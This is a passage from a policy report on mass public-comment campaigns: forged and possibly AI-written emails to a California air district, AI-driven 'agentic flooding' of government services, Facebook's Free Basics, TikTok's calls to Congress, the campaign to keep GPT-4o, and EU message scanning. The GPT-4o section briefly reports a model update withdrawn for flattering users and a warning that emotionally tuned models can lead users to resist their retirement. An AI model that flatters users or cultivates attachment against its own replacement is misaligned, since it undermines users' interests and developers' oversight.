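Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while items on its agenda normally draw fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, the advocacy platform that the public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired. Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates." That implies about four emails for every hundred people contacted, a plausible rate for people who have responded to such appeals before.

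According to Klink, the district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, and staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick started again and produced three times as many emails. If the 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 came in the first and 15,000 in the second. Some people probably appear in both, so the number of individuals behind the emails, real or not, is likely below 20,000.

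In the same interview, Klink wrongly said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that together they would have forced all new construction to go electric. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) notes that opponents including the Southern California Gas Company had also wrongly called the rules a "ban." Genuine emails could therefore have come from people who had been misinformed about the proposal, and checking names would not reveal this.

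### What five replies can show

Besides the volume, several details made the staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Many messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff also examined language patterns and the technical data attached to the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

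As in the European copyright fight, a shared address could simply mean that a web tool had delivered real people's mail. So the district's cybersecurity team asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorized the emails. Of the five who answered, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

The replies show only that the share of unauthorized emails was somewhere between just under 2% and about 99%. It would be 3 of the 172 if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent real emails, and 170 if none of them had. The 60% rate among the five who replied may not hold for the rest, because those five chose to reply. Even if they had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

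The direction of the bias is also unclear. People who discover a forged letter in their name have a strong reason to answer, while people who sent one themselves may see no need to, or may mistake a cybersecurity team's message for a scam. If only 1% of all the emails were unauthorized, a random sample of 172 would still include three or more of them about a quarter of the time, and if those three people all replied, the result would look just like this one. But a firm using an old marketing list would have many dead email addresses, so forged messages would be overrepresented among the non-responses.

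Some people may also have clicked through a form months earlier and forgotten. That could explain one or two of the denials, but it is less convincing with each additional one. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four more people, who all said they had not sent emails, according to QOSHE. However, the Sierra Club supported the rules, and four people is again a very small sample.

The replies make it likely that some of the emails were unauthorized, but they give no usable estimate of how many. About 400 answers from a random sample would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, but the district would have to phone or visit people who ignored the first message. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check.

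CiviClick denies sending any email without the person's consent. It also denies using AI in this campaign, though Clevinger confirmed to Canary Media that the firm offers AI tools to personalize messages. For example, the platform can ask a supporter how a tax increase would affect the family budget, then write an email based on the answer. Some critics doubt the denial because Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored interview, before the controversy, of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and storytelling "at a uniquely granular level."

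The original Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, said in its text that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Later accounts followed the headline, which was much firmer. A coalition of California cities and counties told legislators that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them, although the district's check had found three such people.

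Whether the named person consented to a comment matters more here than whether AI helped write it. Someone who uses a chatbot to put a real opinion into words has taken part in the process, unlike someone whose name is put on a human-written form letter without permission.

### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink, a consultant, said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference." Both claims deserve some caution, because Klink was advertising and supporters of the defeated rule may prefer to blame fraud rather than their own lack of votes. The newspaper did not identify any board member who changed position because of the emails.

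The board faced many other pressures. Klink's wider campaign had recruited nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the district penalized gas appliances, and a court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and many opponents worried about the cost of rewiring their homes.

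The emails could still have influenced the close vote. The board's members are mostly local elected officials, who have good reason to pay attention to thousands of apparent constituents. Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but the count was 7–5, so one member of the majority switching sides would have produced a tie, and reversing the result would have taken two.

### Investigations and a new law

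In March 2026 the Sierra Club sent California's attorney general and four district attorneys a letter from 22 state and local officials asking for a formal investigation, according to its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Canary Media reported in mid-March that no investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since.

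The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group used another platform, Speak4, to email the regional air board. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the messages in their names, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," one of them said. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the apparent senders knew nothing about them. These cases make an isolated error in Los Angeles less likely, but they don't show what share of the emails there was false.

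The legislature acted faster than the prosecutors. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on February 18, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. The Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate gave final approval 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 30.

The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under California's main laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they file about as many, and about as often, as an ordinary person would.

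The law passed by unanimous votes, but its ban covers only fakery that uses AI. If AI played no part in Los Angeles, as CiviClick says, the ban would not have covered any forged emails there. It probably would not have covered the 2017 comments either, since the lead generators relied on old contact lists and the student used a fairly simple program. Other laws on fraud and impersonation could still apply. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

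Enforcement will be difficult too. SB 1159 lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The Assembly committee described these tools as checking images, audio and video, which makes them little help with an emailed comment. The committee also said that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so it was unsure what the change in definition would do.

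Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have to question commenters about whether they had used AI, and that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person by declaring them a machine. California's open-meetings law allows people to comment without giving their real names, and a serious identity check would end that. The committee addressed some of these concerns by adding the protection for people who use AI for their own comments.

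### Agentic flooding

California's legislators were responding to a wider worry that AI will overwhelm public agencies with paperwork. The broadest survey so far is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, August 2026). It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and strains the service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents.

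The researchers used language models to search for candidates across 13 kinds of government service in 12 countries, and a human reviewed each case before it entered the dataset. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that blamed AI for the change. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. They include lawsuits in German social courts, freedom-of-information requests in Australia, and public consultations in Britain, Germany and Japan.

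In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Some letters to German courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues say plainly that their study can't show that AI caused any of this. They selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI, and they had no comparison group. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The researchers argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials' judgments may not be independent, since they read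 the same news and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The argument is strongest where staff could see signs of AI in the submissions.

Complexity may be a bigger problem for regulators than volume. Software can group ten thousand copies of a template in minutes, but ten thousand AI-written comments could raise hundreds of different points, and the agency risks losing in court if it misses an important one. Some of those points will be good. Objector, a British service, scans planning applications for legal grounds to object and drafts the letter, which gives ordinary residents something like the help that developers already buy from lawyers. AI-written letters can also be hard to recognize. In an experiment discussed later, state legislators answered them almost as often as letters written by people.

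Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain in their cases so far to be modest compared with that from earlier mass-comment campaigns. They think services are unlikely to collapse and worry more about how governments will react.

### What the remedies cost

The quickest response is to make submitting harder. Governments did this in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked certain internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, at least for a time. But fees deter poor people most, and determined adversaries may pay them anyway. In-person requirements are hardest on people with disabilities or inflexible jobs, and a limit on the number of filings does not prevent a single 4,000-page filing.

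The researchers favor digital identity checks for the most exposed services, because an agency that knows who is filing can automatically enforce a limit per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. The checks suit benefits claims, where the agency already needs to know who the claimant is. They suit comment dockets less well, because the merit of an argument doesn't depend on knowing who made it.

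Applied to comments, the main options would work roughly as follows:

| Remedy | What it would stop | What it would miss | Cost to real commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a ZIP code | Careless fakes and some outsiders | Names and addresses copied from a marketing list | Very small |
| Confirmation by email | Many comments in real people's names | Invented people with disposable accounts | One extra step |
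| Government identity check | Most invented and borrowed identities | Real people whom a campaign has misled | Loss of anonymity; excludes people without the right ID |
| Limit per person | Repeated filing | One very long filing, or many false names | Falls on people who comment often |
| Fee | Casual bulk filing | Well-funded campaigns | Falls hardest on the poor |

Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine preferred light checks such as ZIP codes, because people worry about leaks when an agency collects more data. Such checks would not have caught the broadband industry's contractors, who had complete addresses. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal that would verify that each commenter is human. Some other agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments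 Process* (2026). Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, who pushed for an investigation in Los Angeles, warned that more safeguards would discourage genuine participants too.

Another approach is to keep accepting comments from everyone but stop rewarding volume. In *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson 2026), the nonprofit RadicalxChange proposes that congressional offices try software that groups similar messages and highlights positions with support from people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand copies of a letter would then count as one view. The paper gives an example of high volume from Sydney, where a go-kart track under threat rallied its fans and, with help from AI, produced 3,682 submissions to the city council, compared with a previous record of 800.

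This comes close to the existing legal requirement that regulators weigh arguments rather than count them. Its weakness is that a campaign could use AI to invent a varied crowd instead of a uniform one. Scully and Henderson rely on checking where messages come from to prevent this, so they still need some form of identity verification.

Agencies could limit the burden by properly verifying a random sample of comments instead of screening everyone. With a few hundred completed phone calls, the South Coast board could have estimated how many of its 20,000 emails were real. But it would have had to be willing to wait for the results before voting.

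## Users mobilized by or against a company: Free Basics, TikTok and GPT-4o

Google's home page helped stop SOPA in 2012. Facebook in India and TikTok in the United States later used their own products to direct users to the officials deciding their future. Users sent many messages, but both companies lost. ChatGPT users later organized against its maker, OpenAI, which brought back a model they wanted and then withdrew it again six months later.

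### Save the Internet and Free Basics

In March 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked for comments on how to regulate internet services such as messaging apps, including whether phone companies could charge extra for them. Volunteers set up a website, Save the Internet, with a ready-made email answering the regulator's 20 questions. The comedy group All India Bakchod promoted the site in a video much like John Oliver's segment on American net neutrality. TRAI received about a million emails within a few weeks, then published them with the senders' email addresses visible.

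The argument soon narrowed to zero-rating, in which a phone company doesn't charge for the data people use on certain sites. Facebook's Free Basics was the best-known example. Customers of one Indian phone company could use approved sites, including Facebook, for free, but paid the normal rate for the rest of the internet. Facebook presented this as a first step online for people who couldn't afford data. Critics objected that Facebook would decide which sites poor people could see.

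On December 9, 2015, TRAI asked whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the website or app, and how else they might provide free access. Facebook urged its Indian users to send TRAI a template message supporting Free Basics and "digital equality." Save the Internet offered its own new template.

TRAI received about 2.4 million comments. TelecomTalk's *80% replies to TRAI consultation process on net neutrality follow Facebook templates* reports that about 1.89 million supported Free Basics, while 484,000 came through Save the Internet and similar forums. Of the Free Basics messages, 544,000 came from a Facebook mail domain. The other 1.35 million came from a Free Basics campaign domain or had no sender email address.

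The regulator, TRAI, complained that Facebook's template did not answer its questions. TRAI had asked about a pricing practice in general, while the messages praised one product. Its chairman called them "not helpful at all," according to The Hindu, but said he could not ignore so many people. The Save the Internet messages were also templates, but they addressed the questions.

TRAI decided to ask Free Basics supporters for their views on differential pricing. It had no way to reach many of them, so it asked Facebook to pass the questions on, by text message if necessary. NDTV reported that TRAI had received no revised responses by the January 7 deadline. The Hindu reported that a TRAI official wrote to Facebook on January 18 that the company's approach would turn the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll."

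Three weeks later TRAI banned the practice. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) bar a phone company from varying the price of data according to its content, or getting the same result through a side deal such as a refund. The company may still give away some data if customers can use it anywhere on the internet. The regulations also allow cheaper access to emergency services and exempt closed networks that don't connect to the internet, unless a company uses one to get around the ban. The fine is 50,000 rupees a day (about $740 at the time), up to 5 million rupees. That is little for a phone company, but TRAI can also order it to withdraw the offer.

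The regulator said phone companies' licenses already required them to give customers access to all lawful content, and an older tariff order barred them from discriminating between similar customers. It also argued that because most Indians were not yet online, whoever chose the free sites would shape their experience of the internet, and that large, established websites would find it easier to join such schemes than new websites would.

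Supporters of Free Basics argued that people would try the free sites and then start paying for the whole internet. TRAI replied that if people were offline because they couldn't afford data, it was unclear how they would pay for it later. It also considered judging each offer separately, as the United States and the European Union did. It chose a flat ban instead because case-by-case decisions would leave companies uncertain and favor those that could afford a long legal fight.

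Facebook's side sent almost four times as many comments as Save the Internet and still lost, so the number of comments clearly did not decide the result. TRAI wrote that most individual comments had not addressed its questions. It also heard from 15 service providers, 8 of their associations and 42 other organizations, and held an open discussion. Its reasoning follows arguments that some of these groups made. Save the Internet's volunteers probably contributed more in the spring of 2015, when they turned an obscure question about phone tariffs into a national issue before Facebook joined in. Their template also gave officials material they could use, without extra effort from the senders.

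Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days of the ruling. The rule allowed for a review after two years, but in 2018 the government went further and wrote net neutrality into internet providers' licenses.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

Because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, American politicians had worried for years that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. In 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operation, but the order failed. In 2023, a Senate bill called the RESTRICT Act had 26 co-sponsors but stalled over the power it would have given officials to restrict foreign technology. A federal commissioner told The Dispatch that TikTok thought the worst was over. Meanwhile, a House committee on China kept working quietly on a narrower bill.

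That committee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the new bill on March 5, 2024, with 20 co-sponsors. It gave ByteDance six months to sell TikTok. If ByteDance refused, American app stores could no longer carry it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee scheduled a vote for March 7.

On the morning of the vote, TikTok sent some users a notification urging them to "speak up against a TikTok shutdown." It opened a page that asked for their ZIP code and gave them a link to call their representative, CBS News reported. On that page, TikTok told them that Congress was "planning a total ban" and would strip 170 million Americans of their right to free expression, according to a letter of protest to TikTok from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). Some users reported having to call before they could use the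 app.

The bill's sponsors called the words "total ban" a lie, because ByteDance could avoid a ban by selling TikTok. TikTok had exaggerated, but China's government had said it would oppose a forced sale, so a ban was a real possibility.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican on the committee, received more than 900 calls, many from "vulnerable school-aged children," his office said in a BBC report carried by The Financial Gazette. Other offices received dozens. Some staff dismissed the callers as uninformed or as pranksters, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*.

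That afternoon the committee approved the bill 50–0. The next day TikTok sent users another prompt, warning that their "freedom to create" was at risk. On March 13 the full House passed the bill 352–65.

### Did the calls change any votes?

No committee member voted TikTok's way despite the calls. It is harder to tell whether the calls pushed undecided members to support the bill, but the sponsors did use them as an argument for it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) says that "our fears are coming to fruition," because a Chinese-owned app was locating Americans and directing them at Congress, which the bill was meant to prevent.

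Still, the order of events suggests that the calls mostly confirmed a decision already made. The bill had leaders from both parties and a vote date before TikTok sent anything. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also heard from intelligence agencies in a classified session on the same day. *TikTok on the Clock* (2024), the committee's own account of how the bill became law, credits that session. That account is weak evidence, since the committee had no reason to credit callers who opposed the bill. Lawmakers also had motives unrelated to the calls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supported the bill, told Fortune (2024) he would hate for Congress to keep its "perfect zero batting average on tech legislation."

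An analyst at the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, wrote that the calls infuriated lawmakers and changed "not one vote". No one can know that about the House vote, in which 65 members voted no. Callers may have influenced some of them, while others had objections about free speech. Trump, who had once tried to ban the app, also announced his opposition to the bill shortly before the vote.

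The effect of calls to Congress is easier to test for SOPA because ProPublica recorded members' positions before and after the blackout. Nobody appears to have kept such a count for TikTok, but the margin of the House vote limits how much the calls could have mattered. House leaders used a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and 75 of the bill's supporters would still have had to switch to defeat it. When the SOPA calls arrived in 2012, most members had taken no public position. TikTok began its campaign two days after the bill appeared and a few hours before the first vote, without the 17 months of groundwork that preceded the SOPA blackout.

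The Senate moved more slowly than the House, which changed the bill in TikTok's favor before senators voted. In April, House leaders attached it to a foreign aid package and extended ByteDance's deadline to sell from six months to nearly a year, though part of that time depended on a presidential waiver. Fortune (2024) reported that this moved the deadline past the November election, to the dismay of some lawmakers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, had asked for the extension. Selling such a large business in six months would have been difficult anyway, so the extension is weak evidence that the calls worked. The Senate passed the package on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day.

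The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether TikTok had broken children's privacy law by using the prompt to ask young users for personal information and direct them to call Congress.

### How TikTok stayed online

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. The following night, TikTok shut off service to American users and told them that Trump, who was about to return to office, had indicated he would work on a solution. Service resumed within a day. Trump, who credited the app with helping him win over young voters, then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale.

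The deal closed on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX together own 45% of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The new company licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and will retrain it on American users' data. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

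TikTok's users therefore kept their app, while ByteDance had to sell most of it at a low price. The script had presented keeping the app and keeping its owner as the same cause. But a caller who wanted to keep watching videos had little reason to care who owned the company, and Congress could satisfy that caller with a sale. TikTok's huge audience eventually helped the company much more as voters whom a president wanted to please than through their phone calls to the House.

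### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The fight over GPT-4o pressed a company, not a legislature. No official had a vote, and OpenAI could reverse itself whenever it liked.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model after 451 days, and removed the old model for most users. During the launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested under the hashtag #keep4o, started a Change.org petition and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Reddit.

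OpenAI quickly reversed its decision. Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) puts the reversal at less than 24 hours later, though other accounts say it took days. Altman wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, and Altman said the company would watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it.

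On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

If OpenAI was counting all ChatGPT users, the 0.1% figure understates demand, because most of them were on the free version and could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

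Users protested again. The host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. The petition had 21,900 signatures a few days after the model's retirement, Government Technology reported, and Change.org's topic page *4o* later showed 23,689 supporters. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) says the model remains available through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to it. Some users tried to rebuild their companions that way. But on February 17 OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API, leaving an older one from November 2024.

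The size of the protest doesn't explain why it worked only once. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu 2026), an independent study of posts under the hashtag, found that posting peaked around the February retirement, when the campaign failed. In August, paying customers had lost the model without warning, and OpenAI could bring it back cheaply while it fixed complaints about GPT-5. By February, users had received two weeks' notice, and most had moved to newer models. OpenAI also had more reason to retire GPT-4o. It had already withdrawn one update for flattering users too much, and it wanted to reduce unhealthy emotional reliance on its products. Families had sued it over suicides connected with ChatGPT. The available evidence doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

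OpenAI refused the GPT-4o campaigners' demand, but they won a lasting change. The company says their feedback shaped the personality of its next models, which gave them part of what they wanted.

### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from the nine days around the first removal. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. Someone running a creative business said that losing a "partner" without notice was a huge blow. Others wrote of grief for a friend who had comforted them through depression, and some used the name they had given the model.

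Lai also examined why private disappointment became a public demand, using a program to search the posts for language about losing a choice and about users' rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Talk of friendship and grief did not clearly differ between the two groups. About half of the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced," also mentioned rights.

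Lai's explanation, that people resist more when someone imposes a change on them, fits the pattern. But complaining about a lost choice is nearly the same as claiming a right to choose, and that overlap alone would produce some of the association. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% asked for the model back. About 13% objected to the way others portrayed GPT-4o's users, for instance as addicted, delusional or fake.

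These percentages are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its classification of reasons, using 200 posts. In that check, a human reader and a panel of models reached moderate to substantial agreement on the main categories. The average account posted about ten times, so the figures also reflect the most committed users.

Both studies record what people felt they had lost, which may differ from what changed in the software. Many users described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim on several generations of OpenAI's models and did not find that the newer ones had lost empathy. It interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment, not a sound judgment that the product had got worse. This seems too sweeping for people who used the model to write or run a business. They had spent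 months learning how to get good work out of one model and had to start again with another, whether or not the new one was as empathetic.

### AI companies and their billion users

No AI developer is known to have used its chatbot or app to ask users to contact lawmakers, though a request that went to a small group or attracted no coverage may have gone unnoticed. Driverless-car companies, which also depend on AI, may have asked riders for help in local disputes.

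AI developers have approached governments in other ways. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, including independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI made this request in its own name. Its abandoned California ballot initiative on children and chatbots comes closest to a mass appeal, but it addressed voters in general. AI companies and their backers have also spent money on elections, as discussed later.

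AI companies could reach many people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. But no single country has most of these users, and few people respond to an appeal. TikTok's 170 million American users average about 390,000 per House district, so the 900 calls to Dunn's office were about one for every 430 users. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million American users would produce about 530 calls per office, or nine hours of work for one staffer taking a call a minute. That would disrupt a day's work, and every member would hear about it, but SOPA's opponents did something similar without a billion users.

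A company's appeal to its users can work. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed long waits or no cars, with a button for emailing the mayor and city council. The city dropped the plan that month. Uber had also advertised heavily and lobbied, so the outcome can't be attributed to the button alone, and the council imposed a cap three years later. But conditions favored Uber's appeal, because many council members were undecided on the proposal and riders could see exactly what they stood to lose.

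An AI company mobilizing its users would probably do best in similar circumstances, when the legislature is undecided and the rule would plainly inconvenience users, and worse when a bill's supporters already have the votes. Facebook's experience also suggests that the company would need to give users a message that answers the question officials are asking. For example, praise for a popular chatbot would not help a regulator decide how developers should test chatbots.

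The subject of the law would matter too. TikTok's prompt hurt its case because lawmakers feared the app's influence over its users. A chatbot that asked people to oppose limits on emotional dependence would invite the same response. EPIC has already cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and lawmakers would surely ask how many of them had received the appeal. A prompt about reporting rules or data centers would be less damaging, though critics could still object to a company using a private conversation for lobbying. A chatbot's appeal would also be harder for outsiders to check than TikTok's message, which people could photograph and give to Congress, because the chatbot could word it differently for each person.

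Companies also can't assume that their users will take their side. The people who loved GPT-4o most spent months attacking OpenAI, but they could become its allies if a government tried to take a model away. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Only a minority of users still preferred GPT-4o by the time OpenAI withdrew it. A law that forced a developer to withdraw its current default model would affect far more people, and many of them might call their representatives without the company asking them to.

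## Child-safety rules: message scanning, age limits and the UK repeal petition

People with no product to defend have started some of the largest campaigns over children's safety online, both for and against new rules. Facebook and TikTok, by contrast, asked their users to defend the companies' own products. A Danish software engineer built a website that people used to send officials huge numbers of emails against an EU plan to scan private messages, and governments dropped the mandatory version. In Britain, more than 550,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Online Safety Act, and ministers refused. Campaigners in Australia and Britain asked for a minimum age of 16 on social media, and both governments agreed.

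### How message scanning would work

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse. Opponents call it Chat Control. The proposal would have let a court or other independent authority issue a "detection order" requiring a messaging or storage service to search what its users sent. An order could cover abuse images already known to investigators, new images, and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child.

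To find known abuse images, software turns each file into a short code called a hash and compares it with a list of hashes of those images. A good system still finds a match after someone resizes the picture, rarely makes a false match, and reveals nothing about files that don't match. New images and grooming are harder to detect because there is no list to compare them with. An AI classifier has to estimate whether the content is illegal, and even a small error rate produces many false alarms when it scans so much material. If people sent a billion innocent pictures a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

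Neither method works in the usual way on apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can read it. The company carrying the message can't read it, so it can't compare the contents with a list. It could obey a detection order only through client-side scanning, which, as EFF explains, searches for content on a person's device before the message is sent.

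Supporters say this leaves the encryption intact. Opponents reply that people use encryption so that only the recipient learns what they wrote, and they could no longer rely on that if a scanner reported some messages to the authorities. Users also could not inspect the list of forbidden images, so they would have to trust every future government not to add other material. And hackers who found a flaw in the scanner could exploit it on millions of phones.

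### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups such as ECPAT, an international network against child exploitation, argue that police often learn of abuse only because a company reports it, since victims may be too young to complain or may depend on the abuser. Survivors also describe the continued sharing of their images as a harm in itself, and police can't stop the sharing if nobody can find the copies. According to Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules*, the Commission says company reports have helped investigators for more than 15 years.

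In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging apps, and Facebook switched off its message scanning in Europe. Over the next 18 weeks, EU-related reports from companies to the American clearinghouse that receives them fell by 58%. In 2021, the EU passed a temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily.

The fall shows how many leads came from scanning, but not how many of them would have helped a child. German federal police judged nearly half of the roughly 205,000 reports they received in 2024 to be irrelevant under criminal law. Opponents cite this as evidence that scanning exposes innocent people's private photos and chats. But the rest amounted to more than 100,000 potentially criminal cases in one country.

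Survivors disagree about scanning too. In *CSA survivor plea to EU Parliament*, That Privacy Guy wrote that without confidential, encrypted communication, they would never have spoken about the abuse, and the resulting convictions would not have happened.

Supporters have also used the internet to sway governments. In September 2023 the Commission's home affairs department paid for ads on X promoting the law in several countries whose governments had doubts about it. It targeted the ads to avoid people interested in certain political and religious topics. The EU's data-protection supervisor later ruled that this targeting broke EU privacy rules.

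### Fight Chat Control and the governments' retreat

The European Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It wanted to exempt encrypted messages from scanning and allow other scanning only of suspects, with a judge's approval. The national governments, which decide together in the Council of the EU, were divided for much longer, and successive Council presidencies revised the text without finding enough votes. Denmark, which took over the presidency in July 2025, revived the proposal for mandatory scanning, including on encrypted apps, and aimed for a vote on October 14.

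That August a 30-year-old engineer in Aalborg, who gave his name only as Joachim, built a website called Fight Chat Control over a weekend. Politico's *One-man spam campaign ravages EU 'Chat Control' bill* (2025) reports that visitors could put together an email and send it to national officials and MEPs at once. Some recipients resented it, as MEPs had in the copyright fight. Lena Düpont, a German conservative MEP, told Politico that the emails were "not a dialog." But a diplomat said that some governments had become more hesitant about the Danish plan, at least partly because of the campaign.

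Germany was the most important of the undecided governments. A law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 member countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, and nearly a fifth of that population lives in Germany. On October 8 the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, ruled out scanning people's chats without suspicion. Denmark abandoned the October vote and withdrew mandatory scanning at the end of the month. EFF credits the public outcry for these decisions.

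The diplomat's remark and the timing make it likely that the emails contributed, but there was other pressure too. Hundreds of security researchers had signed a letter against the plan, and Signal had threatened to leave the EU. Germany also did not have to change its position much, since the previous government had opposed scanning encrypted chats and the new coalition had not yet committed itself. The emails to German officials therefore probably mattered more than those to MEPs, who had taken their position two years earlier and had no vote coming up.

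On November 26, 2025, the Council agreed on a text that would not require scanning but would make the temporary permission for voluntary scanning permanent. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an article from a site critical of the law, which argued that services would come under pressure to scan "voluntarily" because the text rewarded those that did. The critics also feared that its age checks would end anonymous use of messaging services. The campaign had stopped the part that threatened encryption most directly, but companies could still scan the unencrypted messages of people who were not under suspicion.

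### How voluntary scanning lapsed and came back

The temporary law was due to expire on April 3, 2026, and the Commission proposed extending it for two years while negotiations on the permanent law continued. Five votes in the European Parliament decided what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Question | For | Against | Result |
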